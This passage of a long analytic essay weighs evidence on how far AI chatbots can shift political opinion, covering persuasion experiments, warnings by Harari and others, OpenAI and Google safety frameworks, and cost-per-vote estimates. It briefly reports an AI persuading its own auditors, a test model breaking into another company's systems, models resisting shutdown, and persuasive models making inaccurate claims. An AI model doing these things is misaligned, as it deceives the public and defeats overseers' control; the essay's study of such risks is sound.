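The 15.9-point figure comes from 500 people out of tens of thousands, and the main text gives no confidence interval. Judging by the standard errors for other conditions, sampling error alone could shift it by about a point and a half in either direction. The 500 conversations may also include several combinations of features, so the figure can't be attributed to one known combination.

Still, adding up the separate effects gives nearly the same answer. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the reward model moved opinion by 12.7 points, averaged over all eight prompts. In that experiment, the information prompt added about 3 points compared with the average prompt, and personal information added about 0.4, for a total of about 16.1. I therefore think the estimate is roughly right for those models, issues and paid participants. A better model or reward model could exceed it, and an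 ordinary chatbot user shouldn't expect the same effect. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

### The dispute over personalisation

Many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each individual. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways. In the first experiment, they told the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it. Later they trained the fine-tuned models and the reward model on conversations that included these details plus age, gender, party, ideology and other characteristics. Averaged over all the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than a point.

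*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect that looks much larger. In the study, 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another person on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents, both human and AI, were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a human without it.

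Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an 81.2% increase in the odds turns an even chance into a 64.4% chance. Salvi and colleagues report that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This doesn't mean GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of people.

The 81.2% compares an AI that has personal information with a human who doesn't, so it also isn't the effect of personalisation alone. GPT-4 without the information already raised the odds by 21.9%, though this was not statistically significant. Dividing one result by the other (1.812 ÷ 1.219) suggests that personalisation raised the odds by about 49%. That is very roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, still around ten times the UK estimate. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 was only just significant (p = 0.04), and each version took part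 in 150 debates. Small studies that find a significant effect often overestimate how large it is.

The studies' designs also differ in ways that could produce a real disagreement between their results. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue, whatever they believed, and people's opinions tended to harden towards that side in every group except the one facing personalised GPT-4. Participants in the UK had no assigned side to defend. The American debates also had three short stages, and GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences in each. With room for so few arguments, an AI could use information about the listener to choose between them. A model that can make a dozen claims over nine minutes may include a persuasive one without that information.

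Salvi and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. They found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without personal information, and they suspect the gain came from which issues it raised. But nobody has tested the explanation by giving personal information to both brief and long-winded persuaders in the same experiment.

Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that tailored charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A small average gain might therefore combine larger gains from good guesses about people with losses from bad ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the findings on personalisation as mixed. For political conversations, the UK estimate deserves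 the most weight because it is much more precise, and it suggests that personal data helps only a little when an AI can already argue at length.

### What could slow further gains

Hackenburg and colleagues expect conversational AI to keep getting more persuasive in the near future, but they name several possible constraints. Developers may not be able to keep multiplying the computation they use. There may also be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, in which case better training would eventually stop helping too. They think the most important constraint may be people's willingness to hold long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey.

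## The case that AI could control public opinion

The best-known warnings about AI persuasion are older than nearly all the experiments. Most date from 2023, when ChatGPT was still new, and were forecasts based on very few measurements. Some writers expect a government or company to steer the public with AI, while others expect machines to reshape opinion without anyone directing them.

### What the warnings say

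Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post, which doesn't define superhuman persuasion. AI has already achieved it if the term means beating skilled people in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI beat championship debaters and professional canvassers. But no experiment has come close to showing that AI can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

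The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the most dramatic version of this case, also in 2023, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He argues that people build nearly all of their culture out of language, including laws, money and religion, so a machine that masters language gains influence over the rest. He describes three ways this could change political opinions. People may argue online with bots they take for humans, which is pointless because a bot has no opinion to change, while the bot can keep refining its messages. AI may form what he calls fake intimacy with millions of people and use their attachment to sway them. People may also come to rely on a single AI adviser as an "all-knowing oracle" and stop checking other sources. Harari thinks this could end democracy, which depends on people being able to talk to each other. He wants safety checks before release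 and a rule that AI must disclose that it is AI. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, reported a similar warning from him that March.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, make a more careful case. They count any process by which an AI changes its users' beliefs as persuasion, intended or not. (Accidental persuasion also comes up in a later Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.) If AI systems became more persuasive than 99% of people and spread without regulation, they argue, machines would hold most of society's persuasive power, and people's beliefs would increasingly follow the machines' output. Those beliefs might come to depend on the few people who run the systems. They might also drift towards whatever the systems' incentives reward, such as making people more predictable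 or more profitable customers.

In the same paper, Burtell and Woodside raise a good objection to the idea of opinion control, meaning the power to reliably make most people adopt a chosen view despite resistance and countermeasures. They warn against overestimating how precisely anyone can control an idea's effect. For example, Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded food safety standards instead.

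In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2024) calls AI's ability to limit and shape people's capacity to make free and independent decisions "hypersuasion". Much of his concern is with recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or news stories a person sees. He writes that AI can sway public opinion and voting by selectively presenting or withholding information. The chatbot experiments don't test this. Someone who controls a news feed can keep voters from hearing about a scandal without having to argue with them, so a small effect in a nine-minute conversation is little evidence of how much power that person has.

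### Newer warnings and changed views

By 2026 some of the debate had moved from how persuasive AI is to how much it can write. The philosopher Ari Deller argues that developers can train AI to persuade because people can tell when something has persuaded them, but that people often know too little to train it for truth. AI would then keep getting better at arguing for any conclusion, and how convincing an argument is would no longer indicate how good it is. The UK experiments only partly support this, because accuracy sometimes fell and sometimes rose when AI became more persuasive.

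McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, accepts Deller's conclusion but thinks he has the wrong cause. Deller compares AI arguments to moissanite, a stone that passes the thermal test jewellers used to identify diamonds. McKenna points out that the test stopped working because manufacturers flooded the market with moissanite, regardless of how well each stone passed. Likewise, AI arguments would only need to be as persuasive as good human ones, provided there were far more of them than anybody could check.

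This version of the argument has the advantage of not depending on future models being more persuasive, but it also weakens the case for opinion control. McKenna expects people with opposing aims to use AI on every side of a question. So many contradictory arguments might leave the public confused or cynical, but nobody would be controlling its opinions.

The emphasis of Hackenburg's work has also changed considerably. In 2024, he and his colleagues described an "imminent ceiling" for static messages. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, they write that political contests could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, so that a campaign with a better model might beat a rival with a stronger case. They also raise the possibility that an AI with harmful aims could persuade the people responsible for auditing it. The later claims don't reverse the earlier one, which concerned short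 fixed texts rather than conversations.

### The argument step by step

Together, the warnings form a fairly strong argument. An AI persuader doesn't get tired, costs little per conversation and can talk to millions of people at once. Its developers can measure which replies change people's opinions and train it to give more of them. Many people already confide in chatbots and ask them for advice. Whoever controls a popular model could therefore shift opinion across a country before opponents had time to respond.

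Burtell and Woodside predicted in 2023 that an AI could write many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one. The UK experiments used a reward model to do this, and it made the AI more persuasive. The gains were modest, though, especially for commercial models, so the case for opinion control depends on much larger gains in the future.

AI can also keep trying to persuade someone for longer than a person can. Burtell and Woodside give the example of a doctor who wants a patient to exercise but sees them only every few months, while an AI could check in as often as works best. They also suggest that directly persuading millions of people could change mass opinion very quickly, because it would skip the slow process in which people who have changed their minds persuade others. This is an extrapolation, since being able to hold a million conversations doesn't mean that a million people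 will want to have them, and the researchers offer only a comparison with the early internet.

The evidence on trust is similar. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot Microsoft created in China, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its designers optimised it for long conversations, and according to the company's own research, its users averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine when people text each other. Many people will therefore talk to a machine at length, and some become attached to it. Burtell and Woodside give a hypothetical political example in which someone messages a virtual partner after a televised debate, and the partner gently casts doubt on one candidate's competence.

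Harari illustrates the power of attachment with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after claiming in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Harari asks what else an AI could lead people to do if it can lead someone to risk their job. The case shows that a chatbot can strongly affect a person without anyone intending it. But Lemoine is one person out of everyone who had used such systems, chosen because his reaction was so unusual, so his case can't show how often this happens.

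Burtell and Woodside also list reasons why AI might persuade less well than people do. It has no body language or first-hand experience, and many people distrust new technology, especially when a company or government they dislike controls it. People also often adopt the views of those around them, and it isn't clear that a private chat with a machine exerts the same pressure. An operator might create that pressure with thousands of fake accounts that make an opinion look popular.

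The argument's main weakness is that it usually involves one persuader and a passive public, whereas political campaigns have opponents, who can also use AI. If both sides have equally good models, much of the effect may cancel out. To control opinion, someone would need a large and lasting lead in technology or access, or the power to silence everyone else. Burtell and Woodside do discuss unequal access, and expect AI to favor those with money, data and technical expertise. That advantage could make politics less fair well before it gave anyone control of public opinion.

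### Four claims of increasing strength

People who talk about AI "mind control" may have any of four claims in mind. Each needs stronger evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurable influence: AI shifts political opinions | Randomised experiments in which people who talked to an AI end up with different opinions from a control group | Large, precise experiments that find no difference |
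| 2. Superior skill: AI persuades better than skilled people | Better results than prepared, well-paid experts on the same issues with similar audiences | Experts who match AI in a fair contest, including in speech or face to face |
| 3. Decisive influence: AI decides an election or turns mass opinion | Field experiments that measure real votes, combined with evidence that enough voters met the AI to overturn the margin | Tiny effects outside surveys, too few conversations, or opposing campaigns that cancel them |
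| 4. Opinion control: AI can make most people adopt a chosen view | Majorities that adopt whichever position the experimenter picks, even after warnings and counter-arguments | Large groups that hardly move whatever the AI argues, or cheap countermeasures that work |

There is strong evidence that AI can measurably influence political opinions. There is now also good evidence that it is more persuasive than people in text conversations, though much less is known about speech. Whether its influence could be decisive is still an open question, because that depends on how many people it reaches and how they actually vote, and survey experiments measure neither. There is no evidence that AI can control opinion, and the largest effects so far fall well short of that.

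AI could plausibly swing a very close election while having only a small effect on the public as a whole. When a few hundred votes decide the result, even a rainy afternoon or a single leaflet may change it. AI's influence would also be hard to prove afterwards, since many other things could have made the same difference.

A rough calculation shows how different this is from opinion control. The UK researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would move opinion by about 16 points. Suppose that everybody in a country had such a conversation, that everybody moved by the full 16 points, and that nobody argued back. Suppose also that ratings of a policy follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20:

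| Average rating before | Share above 50 before | Average rating after | Share above 50 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31% | 56 | 62% |
| 25 | 11% | 41 | 33% |

The first policy goes from clearly losing a referendum to clearly winning it. The second is still unpopular with two-thirds of the country, even under assumptions that strongly favor the AI. Effects of this size could be very dangerous where the public is closely divided, but they wouldn't let anyone choose the public's views at will. That would need much larger effects, or effects that add up over repeated conversations.

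### How one claim turns into another

Harari makes several of these claims in one essay. Early on, he writes that an AI bot "stands a good chance of influencing us", which later experiments support. By the end, he writes that AI could trap people behind a curtain of illusions that they can't tear away or even notice, which is close to opinion control. He uses "could" and "might" throughout, and no single step is absurd. But he doesn't estimate how many people would change their minds or by how much, so the modest claim doesn't make the extreme one more likely.

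The verb "sway" is similarly ambiguous. Floridi writes that hypersuasion can sway public opinion and voting behavior, which is true whether AI moves a few thousand votes or half the electorate. He then says that this ultimately undermines the integrity of democratic systems, which would require an effect closer to half the electorate.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) says in its headline that 2025 proved Altman right, and its opening points to the danger of "understanding" as a business model. A chatbot that keeps people attached by seeming to understand them may well do harm, but it can do so without being more persuasive than a skilled human. Altman predicted both superhuman persuasion and strange outcomes, and strange outcomes alone don't confirm that AI has become superhumanly persuasive.

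Burtell and Woodside write that persuasion is most effective when it is personal, and cite a finding that 76% of customers are frustrated when companies don't personalise their recommendations. That finding is about shopping, so it is poor evidence about changing someone's politics. In the UK experiments, personalisation added less than half a point.

### How OpenAI treats the risk

OpenAI has changed its position on persuasion risk more than once. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do if a model has them. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four risks, each rated from low to critical: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The critical level for persuasion was close to a definition of opinion control. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Preparedness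 Framework 2.0*: a model would reach that level if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that goes against their own interests.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the framework for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion probably fails the last of the five tests, because opinions tend to change gradually and can change back. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

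Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to do part of the work, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. He asked o3, one of OpenAI's models, to assess the decision. Its response described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research.

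The risk has since returned as "harmful manipulation," one of four systemic risks listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote the framework to meet the requirements of California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Harmful manipulation includes election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The framework's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a standard that suits a cyberattack much better than a slow change in public opinion.

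OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may work better against manipulation than testing them beforehand. That makes sense for a covert campaign on OpenAI's own service, where investigators can look for suspicious accounts. Monitoring would help less against the gradual, unintended influence that Burtell and Woodside describe, because there would be no campaign to find.

The older framework is still in force, though OpenAI is now rewriting it. OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September 2026 the company's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model and linked to the April 2025 version. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the reasons for the rewrite were Astra's hacking ability and an unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during testing, neither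 of which involves persuasion.

### Google's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests of models' ability to manipulate people (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. This is less demanding than OpenAI's old critical level, since the model doesn't have to convince almost everyone. Google calls its threshold exploratory and recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for such a model, reasoning that the harm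 would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the nine Google studies behind the tests, which involved more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Google told models to manipulate participants' beliefs and behavior on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject didn't predict success on another. This is evidence against the idea that persuasive power is a single ability that works equally well on every question. King cautions that behavior in these studies may not carry over to ordinary life. Google is still exploring how to run such tests ethically on deeply held personal beliefs.

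King separates harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses, from rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people act in their own interests. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't account for one-sided use of facts. In the UK experiments, the most persuasive models gave people a large number of facts, most of them accurate and all chosen to support one side. Such a model might shift many votes without using the tactics that Google's researchers count as manipulation.

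## The case that limited reach matters more than persuasive skill

A chatbot that persuades everyone it talks to still can't swing an election if hardly anyone talks to it. Sceptics of mass influence can argue this without disputing the experiments, and some of them worked on those experiments. Ben Tappin worked on both the single-message study and the UK conversation experiments, and Yamil Velez and Joshua Kalla worked on the conversations about basic income. The sceptics doubt that an effect in a survey will carry over to a whole country.

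### Why audiences matter more than arguments

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that most researchers study only one half of a product:

effect on the public = number of people exposed × average effect per person

The number of people a message persuades is the number it reaches times the share of them it persuades. Doubling either factor doubles the result, but reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Suppose a typical campaign video reaches 10,000 people and persuades one in a hundred, or 100 people. Making it three times as persuasive would raise that to 300, while showing the original to a million people would raise it to 10,000.

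The AI experiments fit this pattern. In the UK, even the best combination of methods had less than twice the effect of an average conversation, and audiences differ in size by much more than that. But Tappin's argument is about which messages will have the most influence, and it doesn't show that their combined influence is small.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news however much they use AI, and they expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale. They think AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform how they understand politics. They make two exceptions. AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and governments that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into it. The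 second exception is a big one, because a government that decides what a popular chatbot says about politics doesn't have to compete for attention.

### What campaigns achieve outside surveys

The best evidence that persuasion is harder in real elections comes from field experiments with human campaigners. In these experiments, a campaign visits, calls or writes to randomly chosen voters and leaves the others alone. Researchers then compare the two groups' choice of candidate. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 of these experiments and found an average effect of zero. They then ran nine more, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

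These results don't transfer directly to AI. Most of the AI experiments concern policies, whereas Kalla and Broockman studied candidates in general elections, where most voters learn what they want to know from the party label. A referendum on an unfamiliar question may be easier to influence. An average estimate of zero also doesn't rule out an effect of a fraction of a percentage point. Still, anyone who expects a chatbot to change many votes for president has to explain why it would succeed where door-to-door campaigners have generally failed.

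*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes one encouraging exception for campaigners. The canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on those voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. AI might make this approach much more common, because a chatbot can hold a test conversation for a few cents, whereas Working America had to send people out to hold them.

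The 2024 elections are the sceptics' other main piece of evidence. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the outsized effects many people predicted for generative AI that year did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, they advise worrying more about humans than about AI systems. Their full report, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also warns that alarm can distract from other harms, lead to bad policy and lower people's trust in democracy.

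Much of the fear in 2024 was about floods of misinformation, so the lack of an obvious crisis that year is only weak evidence about persuasive conversations. The election results would also not have revealed a shift of two or three tenths of a point. Linzer and Harper (2025) agree in *Countdown to the Midterms* that generative AI did not cause the catastrophe some feared, but they warn against mistaking this for stability.

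### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the cost of exposing voters to a message. It starts from political scientist John Zaller's observation that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most AI experiments measure only acceptance.

Chen and colleagues first compared chatbots with human persuasion in two survey experiments with about 10,400 participants. In one, some participants chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both the chatbot and the video raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points immediately, and five weeks later the increase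 was about 5 points. In the second experiment, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

They then found out what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat, and later also offered $1. For comparison, they priced YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

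| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect per contact | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 per view | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 per conversation | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 per conversation | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey website Prolific | $2.39 per conversation | 5 points | $48 |

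*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the later journal version gives almost the same range, $48 to $75. On these figures, chatbots are already cheaper than advertising.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's survey effect would remain in a real YouTube campaign, where people look away or do something else. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the advertisements but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its survey effect. They say this could overstate how well chatbots do.

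If advertisements keep 14% of their survey effect, which is the median answer, they cost about $7 per vote instead of $100. If both methods kept their full effect, an advertisement would cost $1 per vote and a chatbot $48 to $74. A chatbot is therefore cheaper only if it keeps at least 48 times as large a share of its survey effect as the advertisement does. It probably does keep a larger share, because typing a reply takes some attention. But if advertisements really keep 14%, chatbots would cost more per vote even if they kept their full effect.

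The comparison also favors advertising in one respect, because the 5-point effect behind the YouTube estimate comes from the three-minute video, and campaign advertisements are much shorter. Adjusting for that would raise the $7 estimate, though probably not by enough to reverse the order.

Chen and colleagues have better support for their claim that chatbot persuasion is hard to scale up. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the $1 offer, and only 73 of them sent the chatbot two or more messages. If about half of American adults saw the same offer and responded at the same rate, the result would be 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes.

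Their case that traditional campaigning, such as a YouTube campaign, is easier to scale is stronger than their headline numbers suggest. They estimate that a month-long YouTube campaign reaching 42 million people would gain only 21,000 votes, close to the 18,600 or so that the Meta offer would gain with the same reach. With the median expert's 14%, however, YouTube would gain about 294,000.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that the newer models it tested outperform campaign advertisements. Doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would halve the cost per vote, but it would not lead more people to reply to the invitation to chat.

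### From a conversation to a vote

A simple calculation shows how much difference reach makes. Suppose that a campaign uses a chatbot to support one side of a referendum with a million voters. The number of votes it gains is:

votes gained = voters × share invited × share who talk × shift × share that lasts × (1 − share cancelled)

Every value below is an assumption, although most come from Chen and colleagues' results.

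| Input | Assumed value | Reason for the value | Most it could multiply the result by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who see an invitation | 50% | Chen and colleagues' scenario for American adults | 2 |
| Share of those who hold a conversation | 0.9% | Response to the $1 offer | 111 |
| Net shift towards the chatbot's side | 13 points | Immediate effect on support for lower tuition fees | 8 |
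| Share of the shift that lasts until the vote | 40% | About 5 of the 13 points remained after five weeks | 2.5 |
| Share that the other side's campaign cancels | 50% | A guess | 2 |

Of a million voters, 500,000 see the invitation and 4,500 have a conversation. The chatbot wins over a net 585 of them. By polling day, 234 remain, and the opposing campaign wins back half. The final gain is 117 votes, or about a hundredth of a percentage point.

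Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10% improvement in any of them has the same effect on the result. But some inputs can improve much more than others, as the last column shows. Half of all voters already see the invitation, so that share can at most double. The share who talk could in theory rise more than a hundredfold, which makes it by far the most important input.

The potential gain from greater persuasive skill is much smaller than from wider reach. A chatbot with complete and permanent control over the opinions of everyone who talks to it, and no opposing campaign, would gain at most 4,500 votes, or less than half a percentage point, because 99.55% of voters never talked to it. An ordinary chatbot could gain 2,600 votes if 20% of the people who saw the invitation replied, with all the other assumptions unchanged.

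The calculation leaves out some factors that could change the total. People who change their minds may persuade their friends, which would raise it. Those who reply to a political chatbot may already care a lot about politics and be harder to move, which would lower it. The calculation also describes a campaign that has to invite strangers to talk, while many people now ask chatbots about politics on their own.

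### What happened around the 2026 midterms

Estimates of how many Americans asked AI chatbots for election information before the November 2026 elections vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults, or roughly 20 million people, did so, and that most of them wanted to know about candidates or issues. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults conducted between 12 and 18 October (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

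A survey for the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found that 40% had used AI for election-related information. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Someone who once asked a chatbot what a senator does might say yes to a general question about elections and no to a question about this year's election. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, found that 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate.

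NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people who used AI to research their ballot and even to decide whom to support. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and sometimes recommended candidates. A wrong answer about how to vote could keep someone from casting a valid vote without changing their opinions, and the persuasion experiments don't measure this harm.

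Campaigns also began using chatbots to start conversations with voters. Ace Parsi's campaign for Congress in West Virginia texted voters this way, although Parsi, a Democrat, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI". He has also drafted a proposal to block data centers that lack local support. CBS News found that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with such systems, which can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds.

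Texting might ease the shortage of conversations that Chen and colleagues ran into, because replying to a text takes less effort than clicking on an advertisement and starting a chat. But most of the enthusiasm comes from people who sell the technology. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion supplies AI texting bots, says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it gives campaigns "a trained AI employee" to discuss subjects like police reform and taxes. Others in the political texting business told NPR that campaign texts are a limited and annoying tool, and that AI won't improve them.

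Counting conversations can't show whether reach matters more than persuasive skill. That would take a field experiment, and Kalla and Broockman's results are a good reason to insist on one, because the campaigns they studied reached many voters but had little persuasive effect.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, is the most careful study of what chatbots told voters. Between 31 October and 3 November, the project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants sent questions from their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of their earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Most audits send questions through a developer connection instead, which misses whatever the chatbot has learned about an individual.

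Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans), without being shown which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers with the same memory setting.

Memory moved answers slightly towards the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Across all the questions, the extra difference in slant in either direction was about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Individual answers could change much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. The slant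 came mostly from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

These preliminary findings mostly support Nyhan and colleagues' expectation that AI will reinforce existing patterns. If Democrats get slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans get slightly more Republican ones, the public may become a little more divided, but it doesn't move as a whole towards either party. The Princeton group measured the answers, not their effect on votes. Comparing answers with memory on and off also can't reveal a slant that ChatGPT shows to everyone, which is the kind that could move the whole public in one direction.

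### When voters come to the chatbot

The best reply to the sceptics is that exposure to chatbots is growing without any help from campaigns. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew figures showing that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter use one every day, according to the Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026).

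Few Americans get news from chatbots. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 9% of adults did so often or sometimes and 75% never did. The share has since risen, according to Haner (2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*. Among people who get news this way, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, so they don't seem to trust the answers blindly. Many more Americans, about 65%, report seeing AI-written summaries in search results at least sometimes.

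Chatbots could reach many more voters than the referendum calculation assumed if people consulted them voluntarily. Suppose 8% of voters ask a chatbot about the vote, all of their chatbots argue for the same side, and the other assumptions stay the same. The gain rises from 117 votes per million to about 2,080, or a fifth of a percentage point, even though the chatbots are no more persuasive. If 40% of voters asked, the gain would be about one percentage point.

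This scenario requires something that hasn't happened, though. Asking a chatbot where a candidate stands on tariffs is very different from spending nine minutes with one instructed to change the user's mind. The companies behind the most popular chatbots would also all have to favor the same side, or one company would need most of the market. People might notice the bias and switch chatbots. The 8% figure therefore measures an opportunity for persuasion, and nobody knows how much took place.

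Still, the sceptics' argument applies mainly to outsiders who have to compete for attention. A company with hundreds of millions of users already has reach, and so does a government that can tell such a company what to do. For them, Tappin's formula implies that persuasive skill matters more than reach, because if the audience is fixed, any change in the total effect has to come from how persuasive the chatbot is. Chen and colleagues also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust and feel attached to them, which studies can't test with a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

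The other reply is that small effects can decide close races. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) cites an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, roughly four times the typical effect of political advertisements. It adds that AI lowers the cost of entry for campaigns. That might matter most in local races, where candidates have little money and voters know little about them.

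In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A gain of 117 votes per million would have been about 700 votes, enough to change the result. But the 117 depends on a 13-point shift on a policy that few people had thought much about. If a chatbot moved only 3% of the people it talked to from one presidential candidate to the other, the gain would be about 160 votes, and Bush would still have won. Nobody could have known in advance that Florida would be so close, so a campaign trying to win this way would have to pay for conversations in every state that might be close.

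## Whether the newest models persuade better than older models and skilled people

An organisation whose chatbot already has a large audience gains influence mainly by making the chatbot more persuasive. This could happen without deliberate effort, because each new model is better than the last at mathematics, programming and reasoning, and persuasion may improve along with them. In the UK conversation experiments, larger models were only slightly more persuasive, but the newest models tested dated from early 2025. Researchers have since compared later models with campaign advertisements and skilled people.

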